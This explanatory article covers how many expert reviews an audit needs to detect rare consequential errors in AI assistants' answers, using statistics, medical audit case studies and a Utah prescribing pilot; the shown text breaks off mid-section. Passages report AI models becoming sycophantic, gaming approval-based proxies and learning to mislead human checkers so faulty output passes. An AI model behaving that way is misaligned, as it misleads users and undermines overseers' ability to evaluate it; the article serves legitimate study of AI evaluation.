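# How many expert reviews it takes to detect rare, subtle errors in AI assistants' answers

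## What an expert audit of an AI assistant measures

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. In an expert audit, qualified people (physicians for medical answers, tax advisers for tax answers) read a sample of the assistant's answers and record which ones contain a serious error. Experts can't review every answer, because a popular assistant writes millions a day and a careful expert can review only a few an hour. Developers therefore rely on signs of quality that are easier to collect, such as a user's thumbs-up or a high automated score. An audit checks whether the answers that look good by those signs are in fact good.

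An expert audit measures whether an AI assistant's answers are free of *consequential errors*, which are mistakes or omissions that could cause material harm if the user acted on the answer. The *gold standard* is the correct judgement of whether an answer contains such an error. Expert grades measure it imperfectly, because experts overlook errors and disagree with one another. A *proxy* is a sign of correctness that is easier to obtain, and the *proxy–gold gap* is how much better the answers look by the proxy than by the gold standard.

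### How developers train and monitor on a proxy

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the assistant in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain that untimed panels of experts are too expensive to use at scale, so developers collect ratings from individuals in a hurry. They add that even those ratings are too expensive to gather during training, so developers use an automatic score to approximate them.

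This procedure does not require the preferred answer to be correct. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

Monitoring relies on similar signals. Before a launch, developers run automated test sets and A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the developer compares their thumbs-up rates and usage with everyone else's. Developers also check for particular kinds of bad output. For GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling real user traffic.

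OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had only that impression to weigh against the metrics, and OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. This was a fault of manner that became obvious within days, whereas a missed drug interaction in one answer out of a hundred would probably go unnoticed for much longer.

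### Why an answer can score well and be wrong

A user can see at once whether an answer is clear, friendly and thorough, but someone who has to ask about a drug dose usually can't tell whether the dose given is right for a patient with failing kidneys.

A measure can predict users' approval accurately without showing whether answers are true. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average score from the team's reward model, which predicted these reactions, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions. But the model was poor at separating factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. When they gave it heavy weight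 in training, users left 28% more hearts, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

Lay readers catch some medical errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults fifteen chatbot conversations, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the case, 42% to 77% of participants disagreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate, while 11% to 36% accepted it. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was inaccurate. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians grade answers from an early language model. Lay readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

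An audit has to ask its experts directly whether an answer contains a consequential error, because even experts' preferences between answers depend on other qualities too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians' choices between pairs of answers with the same clinicians' scores for each answer. In 39% of votes the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on accuracy, and in 46% it scored no higher on harmlessness. These figures include ties between two perfectly safe answers; the clinician chose the less accurate answer in only 2.1% of votes and the more harmful one in 4.0%. Still, length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

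Training can also make the remaining errors harder to see. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on approval-like signals and had people check the output under a time limit of three minutes for a reading question and ten for a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across their three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the checkers wrote. The models were tiny by current standards and the checkers were rushed, so the effect may differ in size when an unhurried physician checks a modern assistant. Even so, training a modern assistant against a proxy such as approval would plausibly remove the errors that the proxy detects and leave the others in place.

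### Why a deployed assistant has no gold standard to consult

The gap between a proxy score and a gold standard is easy to measure when the gold standard is itself a program. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large fixed reward model as the gold standard because enough human labels would have cost too much. They then trained smaller proxy models to imitate the large one. As they optimised answers harder against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

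Later experiments also use a model in place of the expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on the "expert" model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps, even after repeated updates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that inferences from the 2022 result to deployed systems are weakened by its synthetic set-up, in which the "ground truth" was a stand-in for human labels.

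No program can reliably check all of a deployed assistant's answers. Exam questions come with answer keys and some code comes with tests, but a patient's free-form question about two medicines and a rash comes with neither. If a developer had a program that could reliably tell right medical advice from wrong, it would use it to train the assistant and have much less need for an audit. Without one, experts have to read the answers one at a time.

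### From the gap to an error rate

For right-or-wrong grades the gap has an exact definition. Call an answer *approved* if it passes the proxy, for instance because its score clears a threshold that the developer has set. Then

gap = (share of answers approved but wrong) − (share of answers right but not approved)

This equals the share of answers approved minus the share that are right, because answers on which the proxy and the gold standard agree cancel out.

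Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are approved, and nine of those 900 are wrong. Of the 100 unapproved answers, 40 are right, perhaps because they correctly refused a request, which Han and colleagues found that users seldom reward. Approved wrong answers make up 0.9% of the total and unapproved right answers make up 4.0%, so the gap is −3.1 percentage points. The assistant looks worse than it is, because 90% of its answers are approved but 93.1% are right. The 40 underrated answers more than offset the nine errors in this gap, but they don't help the nine users who received wrong advice.

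For this reason, an audit of hidden errors examines only approved answers. None of these can be right but unapproved, so the subtracted term is zero and the gap is the share that are wrong, which is nine out of 900, or 1%. This share is called the *error rate*, written *p*. Estimating this single proportion is much simpler statistically than measuring how far two standards diverge. However, the audit misses good answers that the proxy marks down and errors among the answers the proxy rejects, some of which users may also have read.

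### A running example and the terms it needs

The calculations from here on use an invented case, and its figures, including the two for grading mistakes below, are not estimates for any product. A developer runs a medical assistant, and 1% of its approved answers contain a consequential error. A physician needs 20 minutes to review an answer and charges $150 an hour, so each review costs $50 and a thousand reviews cost $50,000. For comparison, a 2025 OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, put the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim at 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. A major incorrect claim may be harmless, so a 1% rate of consequential errors is at least conceivable. Lay opinion costs far less than a physician's. Denecke and Gabarron paid CHF 1,500 to recruit their participants, or less than one franc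 for each conversation a participant judged.

In a *random sample*, every approved answer has the same chance of being included. The developer might have a computer randomly pick 1,000 of last month's two million approved answers. If the physicians instead read the answers that users complained about, they would measure the error rate among those answers, which could be far above or below 1%.

A *confidence interval* shows how far a sample result may be from the truth by chance alone. If graders who made no mistakes found 10 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 audits. Signals that cost little to collect, such as user reactions, allow much finer measurement. Han and colleagues had a million prompts in each arm of their A/B test, enough to distinguish a reaction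 rate of 0.128% from one of 0.100%, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 0.019 to 0.037 percentage points. Collecting two million physician reviews instead, at $50 each, would cost $100 million.

An audit can wrongly report a problem or wrongly give an all-clear. Under one crude rule, perfect graders read 100 answers and the auditor reports a problem if any of them contains an error. If the true error rate is 0.1%, which the developer is willing to tolerate, the auditor still reports a problem about 10% of the time, and each such report is a *false positive conclusion*. If the true rate is 1%, which the developer is not willing to tolerate, there is still about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all 100 answers are sound, and the resulting all-clear is a *false negative conclusion*.

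*Power* is the chance that the audit detects a gap of a stated size when the gap exists. The crude rule has 63% power to detect a gap of 1%. Power depends on the size of the gap, so the same 100 reviews would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 10%.

Individual graders make mistakes too, and these need separate names. *Sensitivity* is the chance that a grader flags an answer that contains a consequential error. In the running example it is 70%, so a physician who reads ten wrong answers flags seven of them on average. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that a grader flags an answer that contains no such error. It is 2% here, or two flags in every hundred sound answers. (Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a grader who accepts a wrong answer. In an audit, where a flag is the positive result, that slip is a missed error.) With one physician reading each of 1,000 approved answers,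 the expected counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a consequential error | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Contains none | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 27 | about 973 | 1,000 |

Although the physician correctly judges 98% of the sound answers, false alarms outnumber real errors found by nearly three to one. These false alarms increase the number of reviews an audit needs.

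*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two physicians read the same 100 answers and each flags ten, with five in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flags, or 90% of the answers. If each had flagged ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between human experts and a language model grading open-ended exam answers. The correction for chance matters most when errors are rare. If two physicians each flag two answers out of 100, and never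 the same one, they agree on 96% of the answers but have a kappa slightly below zero.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) re-examines older ratings of text summaries. Crowd workers' scores correlated fairly well with each other (0.61 to 0.63), but their overall scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.068). Experts can share mistakes too, for example if two physicians learned the same outdated guideline.

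## Defining an error and the smallest gap that matters

Experts often disagree because nobody has told them exactly what to flag. Suppose an answer suggests double the usual dose of a mild antihistamine and doesn't warn the user against driving. One physician flags the dose, another flags the missing warning, and a third passes the answer because the user would probably just feel sleepy. Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to decide what to count, whether omissions are mistakes, how much harm makes a mistake consequential, and what error rate to tolerate.

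### Claims, answers, conversations and users

An assistant's error rate depends on whether it is measured per claim, per answer, per conversation or per user each month. In the running example, 1% of approved answers contain a consequential error. The table converts that rate to the other units using invented assumptions: an answer makes 20 claims, a conversation has five answers, a user reads 30 answers a month, and errors occur independently.

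| Unit | Share with at least one consequential error |
|---|---|
| Claim | 0.05% |
| Answer | 1% |
| Conversation | 4.9% |
| User, over a month | 26% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because an assistant that misunderstands a user's illness may give several bad answers in a row. Clustering would lower the figures for conversations and users, but the choice of unit would still matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for another rare event, possible signs of psychosis or mania in what users write. An estimated 0.07% of users active in a given week show these signs, but only 0.01% of messages do, a sevenfold difference.

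A single answer is usually the most practical unit, because the proxy scores answers and a user typically acts on one answer at a time. The physician still needs to see the earlier messages, because a normal dose of ibuprofen that is fine for most adults is dangerous for a user who mentioned kidney disease four messages before. The auditor should also decide in advance whether a later correction cancels an error. It is safer to count the error anyway, since the user may already have taken the tablet.

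Reviewing several answers from one conversation saves time, because the physician reads the background only once, but related answers carry less information than unrelated ones. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of answers from each conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With five answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 1,000 answers from 200 conversations are worth about 556 unrelated ones. A simple random sample mostly avoids the problem. If every conversation has five answers, 1,000 answers drawn from two million will include, on average, only about one pair from the same conversation.

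### How much harm makes an error consequential

The severity threshold can change the error count even more than the choice of unit can. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) uses the World Health Organization's categories to sort a system's failures by the harm they would cause if someone followed its recommendations unchecked. It classifies 48.3% of the failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as mild harm, and 7.5% as moderate harm, which means that the patient would need further treatment or suffer permanent damage. Only one failure was potentially severe. The system recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, without accounting for the patient's use of it to control heart rate.

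Counting every failure in that evaluation would give a total about twelve times as large as counting only failures that caused moderate harm or worse. The broader count is easier to measure because common events need smaller samples, but nine in ten of those failures would do little or no damage. The "moderate or worse" threshold fits the definition of a consequential error, which requires material harm.

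The experts need this threshold in writing, with examples on either side of it. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, suggest having several people label a small pilot set and compare their labels, then revising the written instructions where the labels differ. An auditor should do this before the experts grade the real sample, because if the definition changes halfway through, the early grades can't be compared with the later ones.

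### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

Many serious medical errors are omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, revised in 2026, that counts both omissions and harmful advice. They started with questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically, then selected and rewrote 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists then chose ten ways to change each case's details without changing the right advice, which produced 1,000 variants.

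For each case, the team listed actions a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular antibiotic. Eight language models generated 17,278 options, which the team merged into 4,249. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale, for 12,747 ratings in all. A score of 7 or more means the physician should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of *omission*. A score of 3 or less means recommending it is an error of *commission*. Scores of 1 and 9 mark severe potential harm, and all three raters had to agree before an error counted as severe. An automated grader then compared each model's free-text advice with the list.

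The advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who never recommends anything, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

If the benchmark had ignored omissions, at least four-fifths of the severe errors would not have been counted. A model with severe errors in 24.6% of cases might have scored about 5%, assuming a typical mix of errors and no more than one per case. The adviser who recommends nothing would have scored 0%, because all of its errors are omissions. Under that definition, a developer could improve its audit result by making the assistant vaguer.

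Counting only errors of commission can also change which model looks safest. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models separately for harm by commission and harm by omission, with Claude Opus, one of the six, as the grader. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average score for commission (0.09) and the second-highest for omission (1.13). Claude Opus had the lowest for omission (0.79) and scored 0.16 for commission.

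Omissions are harder to define because any answer leaves out almost everything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a generalist may not have treated as part of the job. Their benchmark grades each reply as a full specialist consultation, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two tablets are safe together expects a shorter answer. A workable rule for an audit is to count an omission only if a competent professional answering the same question would have included the point and leaving it out could cause moderate harm or worse.

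### Why benchmark rates are not rates in ordinary traffic

Wu and colleagues describe the rates of 2.9% to 24.6% as indicators for the selected NOHARM cases, not as real-world event rates, so they don't measure the share of medical answers that endanger ChatGPT's users. The cases came from questions that had puzzled a physician enough to ask a specialist, and the team then picked those with enough detail and clinical importance. Ordinary users ask many easier questions. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its mental-health tests, for which it chose conversations likely to draw bad responses.

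An assistant can have a high error rate on a benchmark of hard questions and a much lower one in traffic. If one question in 20 is as hard as the benchmark's, and the assistant errs on 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, its overall error rate is just under 1%. An auditor can't calculate this overall rate from the benchmark alone, because the benchmark doesn't measure the share of hard questions in traffic or the error rate on easy ones.

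The number of items in a benchmark can also make it seem more precise than it is. NOHARM has 1,100 items, made up of 100 cases in 11 versions each. Scores for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so by the clustering formula above, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this by calculating their confidence intervals from whole cases.

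### Why no sample can prove a gap of zero

If 500 flawless reviews of ordinary traffic find no errors, the true error rate may still be 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 500 contains no errors about 61% of the time (0.999^500). In the running example, a rate of 0.1% means 2,000 wrong answers a month. An audit can show only that the error rate is probably below a stated figure, called the *margin*. The margin is the largest gap that the developer or regulator would tolerate, and they have to set it before the audit.

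*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains how medical researchers use a margin to compare a new treatment with an established one. In a *non-inferiority test*, they calculate a confidence interval for how much worse the new treatment is, and the new treatment passes if the whole interval is below the margin. In an *equivalence test*, the interval must also rule out the new treatment being better by more than the margin.

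An audit of approved answers needs only the non-inferiority test, because an error rate lower than expected is not a problem. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that this one-sided test also needs fewer participants than an equivalence test of the same power. Finding 10 errors in 1,000 answers gives the interval of 0.5% to 1.8% described earlier. The assistant then passes if the margin is 2%, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is 1.5%, even though the measured rate is only 1%.

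Auditors sometimes use an ordinary significance test instead, and are reassured when it finds "no significant difference". If physicians' own answers contain consequential errors 1% of the time and the assistant's 3%, an auditor who checks 100 of each might find one error in the physicians' answers and three in the assistant's. That difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 percentage points in the assistant's favour to 6 points against it, so the sample is too small to show whether the assistant is worse. Axelsson recommends calling such a result inconclusive, and notes that researchers often present it as support for non-inferiority.

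The choice of test can lead researchers to opposite advice from similar data. *Superiority and non-inferiority* (Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst, 2018) describes two HIV trials that compared raltegravir with an older class of drugs. In both trials raltegravir did slightly better, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. One team tested whether raltegravir was worse by less than 12 percentage points, and concluded that it was an acceptable alternative. The other tested whether it was better, and concluded that there was no advantage in switching. Dunn and colleagues argue that researchers should emphasise the interval over the verdict. The first team's interval ruled out any disadvantage greater than 4.7 points, which is much more useful to know than that raltegravir met the 12-point margin.

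### Setting the margin

A margin of 1% sounds strict until someone multiplies it by the traffic. Platformer, a technology newsletter, did this for OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania: 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. For an audit, the auditor also needs the chance that a consequential error actually harms someone, because many users check the advice, ignore it or are lucky. The margin then follows from the amount of harm that the developer or regulator will accept:

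margin = tolerable cases of harm per month ÷ (answers per month × chance that an error causes harm)

The running example has two million approved answers a month. If one consequential error in 200 causes harm, which is an invented figure, the possible margins compare as follows:

| Margin | Wrong answers per month at the margin | People harmed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 100 |
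| 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 10 |

The chance that an error causes harm is the least certain number here. If it is one in 2,000 rather than one in 200, a margin of 1% allows ten cases of harm a month instead of a hundred. Auditors will seldom know this chance to within a factor of ten, so they should publish the figure they used.

A limit on total harm also becomes stricter as more people use the assistant, even though each user's risk stays the same. A developer could reasonably object that an assistant with a 1% error rate may prevent more harm than it causes if people would otherwise get worse medical advice or none. Wu and colleagues make a similar point with their adviser who recommends nothing. This argument justifies a looser margin only if there is evidence of what users would otherwise do.

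Cost also tends to widen margins. According to *What differences are detected by superiority trials*, medical researchers often start with a small difference and increase it until the sample size is achievable. Zhong (2009), in *How to Calculate Sample Size in Randomized Controlled Trial?*, recommends that clinical experts and statisticians choose the margin together and never change it afterwards. If the audit needed for a 0.5% margin is unaffordable, the honest course is to report that the budget is too small to test it.

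The margin should also stay tied to a fixed standard. Axelsson warns that when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can decline a little at every step. If an assistant's error rate rose by 0.4 percentage points with each new version, every version could meet a margin of 0.5 points, but after five versions the rate would have risen from 1% to 3%. A ceiling on the error rate itself prevents this.

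### The British Columbia Cancer Registry audit

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) used an equivalence test to audit a language model in routine use, a text classifier and not a chatbot, in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*. The British Columbia Cancer Registry must record certain tumours, called reportable tumours. Each year, older rule-based software flags about 127,000 pathology reports that seem to describe one. About 38,000 of these are false alarms, which experts used to remove by hand. The registry wanted the classifier to take over much of this work.

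The team drew a random sample of the reports that the older software had picked out. The classifier and an expert judged each one separately, and the expert didn't know how any software had labelled it. The team calculated the sample size with this formula:

N = 2 × [(z(1−α/2) + z(1−β)) ÷ δ]² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the experts' expected accuracy, which the team put at 98%, and δ is the margin, 2 percentage points. The two z values come from the normal distribution and reflect how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. The team set α, the risk of wrongly declaring the classifier equivalent, at 0.05. They set β, the risk of failing to recognise a classifier that really is equivalent, at 0.025, and described this as 97.5% power. Both z values are then 1.96, and the calculation runs:

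- (1.96 + 1.96) ÷ 0.02 = 196, and 196² = 38,416
- 38,416 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 753
- 2 × 753 = 1,506 reports

In testing, the classifier was 98% accurate on reportable tumours and 90% accurate on non-reportable ones, but in the audit its accuracy was 85% and 70%. The team traced the drop partly to their training data, in which they had deliberately over-represented unusual non-reportable tumours, and partly to decision thresholds that didn't suit real reports. They trained a simpler system on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and it scored 98% and 92% in new tests. A repeat audit found similar accuracy in production, and the team concluded that the system was equivalent to the experts within the margin.

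The first audit strongly supports checking real traffic, since the tests had shown no sign of the problem. The fall from 98% to 85% would probably have been obvious in the first hundred of its 1,506 reports. Sample size mattered more for the repeat audit, which had to support a claim that the system was good enough. Several features of the design weaken that claim.

The 2-point margin was generous. Experts with 98% accuracy are wrong 2% of the time, so the margin would allow a system to be wrong 4% of the time, twice as often. The registry receives about 89,000 reports of genuinely reportable tumours a year through the older software, so missing another 2% would mean 1,780 more missed reports a year. Gondara, Arbour and their co-authors give the registry's target for missed tumours as below 2% in their 2025 paper. A system that missed 3% would fail that target, but by the same approximation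 as the formula, it would still pass the audit about 42% of the time. In the running example, a 2-point margin would allow the error rate to triple, from 1% to 3%.

Gondara and colleagues also use the experts both as the comparator, with an accuracy of 98%, and as the gold standard for judging the classifier. These roles are incompatible because, if the experts mislabel 2% of reports, a flawless classifier would disagree with them on that 2% and appear only 98% accurate. A classifier that independently mislabels 2% of reports would appear about 96% accurate. A fair comparison would have needed a better standard than either, such as a panel that re-examined the reports on which the classifier and the expert disagreed.

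Each expert had one minute per report, which may be enough for routine reports but makes mistakes on difficult ones more likely. In this audit, hasty mistakes would usually have added disagreements and so made the classifier look worse. An expert who rushes through an assistant's answers, however, is likely to overlook errors, which makes the assistant look better.

The formula also doesn't quite match the design. Zhong gives it for trials with two separate groups of patients, where N is the size of *each* group, so taken literally it requires 3,012 reports. In the registry's audit, the classifier and the expert judged the same reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1,506 shared reports is the right number, and if both tend to get the same difficult reports wrong, fewer are enough. But if the experts are the gold standard, only the classifier's accuracy has to be estimated, and the formula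 without the factor of 2 gives 753.

The stated power of 97.5% applies to a one-sided test. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference in both directions, which reduces the power to about 95%. Equivalence also seems to hold only for reportable tumours, because 92% accuracy on the others is 6 points below the 98% expected of experts.

### Whether equivalence tests need fewer reviews

Ruling out a 2-point difference with an equivalence test takes about as many reviews as detecting one with a *superiority test*, the usual test of whether one option is better than another, provided that the confidence level and the power are the same. Dunn and colleagues show that the two sample-size calculations are practically the same once researchers choose a particular difference to detect. Gondara and colleagues, however, chose an equivalence test partly because, they write, it typically needs a smaller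 sample. They argue that it concerns differences within a stated margin, not any difference at all. But researchers planning a superiority test also choose a particular difference to look for, because no finite sample could detect every difference, however small.

In practice those settings often differ, usually in ways that make the equivalence test larger. Axelsson reports that researchers commonly aim for 80% power in superiority trials and 90% in the others. With the registry's other figures, the formula gives 770 reports at 80% power, 1,030 at 90% and 1,506 at 97.5%. The margin matters more, since halving the registry's margin to 1 point would quadruple the sample from 1,506 reports to 6,024. *What differences are detected by superiority trials* argues that a tolerable loss should logically be smaller than a difference worth detecting, although Dunn and colleagues think the two should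 be equal.

These sample sizes also assume that the two options are equally good. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, note that researchers usually plan non-inferiority trials on that assumption, and that the required number changes if it is wrong. If the registry's classifier were 97% accurate, 1 percentage point worse than the experts, the team would need about 7,500 reports to have the same chance of showing that it is within the margin.

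## How many answers to review if experts made no mistakes

Suppose a physician flags every consequential error and never flags a sound answer. The number of reviews needed still depends heavily on what the auditor wants to claim. If the error rate is 1%, 161 reviews give a good chance of finding at least one error, but measuring the rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,100. The figures below are minimums because real physicians make grading mistakes. Until the discussion of clustering, they also assume a random sample of unrelated answers.

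### Ruling out an error rate with a clean record

If the error rate is p, n unrelated answers are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. To exclude an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough reviews that a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 1%, the calculation is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

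| Error rate to exclude | Clean reviews required | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | $7,450 |
| 1% | 299 | $14,950 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 |

The number of answers to review hardly depends on how many the assistant gives. A random sample of 299 answers with no errors rules out an error rate of 1% whether the assistant gives 50,000 answers a month or two million.

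Medical researchers use a shortcut for side effects that never appear in a trial. Applied to reviews, it gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence after n clean reviews, because −ln(0.05) is about 3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the full formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence and raises the number of reviews needed for a 1% error rate from 299 to 459.

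The limit applies to the error rate across all answers, and a small group of answers may have a much higher rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If only 30 of the 299 clean answers concern children, the upper limit for answers about children is 9.5%. Language models' errors can be very concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model thousands of variants of the same school maths problem, and about 82% of its failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. A medical assistant could similarly have an overall error rate well below 1% but be wrong nearly every time someone asks about one drug.

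### Why good assistants often fail a zero-error test

An audit that allows no errors needs few reviews, but it fails many assistants whose true error rate is below the margin. With 299 reviews and a margin of 1%, an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the margin, passes only 74% of the time. An assistant needs a true rate of about 0.035%, or one error in 2,800 answers, to pass 90% of the time.

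The same problem arises in drug safety. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the study expected about 16 such problems in that population, so finding none was unlikely, and it added comparison groups of other patients.

An auditor can allow for a few errors by reading more answers. If an assistant passes any plan in the table below, the result rules out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that an assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% passes.

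| Errors allowed | Reviews | Cost | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $14,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | $23,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | $31,400 | 87% |

The auditor has to choose a plan before reading any answers. Suppose the auditor plans 299 reviews, finds one error, and then extends the sample to 473 in the hope of finding no more. This gives an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

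In the running example the true rate is 1%, so the assistant meets a margin of 2%, but it would produce 149 answers without an error only 22% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes nearly 1,000 reviews and costs nearly $50,000, because the two rates are close and the plan must allow about a dozen errors.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review its prescriptions in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's schedule. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the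 system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician.

If physicians never made mistakes and found no consequential errors, the upper limits on the error rate would be:

- after 100 patients, 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%
- after 500 patients, 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

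In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser said the second stage would cover "the next approximately 500 patients". If that brings the total to 600, the limit falls to 0.5%. Combining the stages is valid only if the company doesn't change the system between them. According to Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*, physicians in an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no errors in a class, the limit for that class would be 1.2%.

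The company's targets for moving to the next stage allow some disagreement with physicians. ABC News lists them as 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. An agreement rate of 95% allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. The disagreement rate isn't an error rate, because some disagreements will be about which of two acceptable creams to prescribe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch. If clinicians disagreed with 4% of recommendations in the pilot, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 cases would be less than 2%.

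The absence of serious adverse events is weak evidence that the system makes few errors, because most errors don't seriously harm anyone. Suppose the system made a consequential error for 10% of patients, and one in 200 of those errors caused a serious event (the invented rate used earlier to set a margin). There would still be a 78% chance of no serious events among 500 patients.

The acne system is also easy to audit because it treats only adults with mild to moderate acne and chooses from preapproved topical treatments, so 500 cases cover much of what it can do. The same number of answers from a general medical assistant would include only a few on any one condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is explicitly not an endorsement of the technology. It lets the company share anonymised data with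 outside auditors vetted by the office, who could use the real counts to calculate limits like these.

### Finding at least one error

An auditor who only wants to show that the error rate isn't zero can stop at the first certain error. The chance of finding at least one in n reviews is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 80% power, this has to reach 0.8, so the chance of a clean record has to fall to 0.2:

n ≥ ln(0.2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

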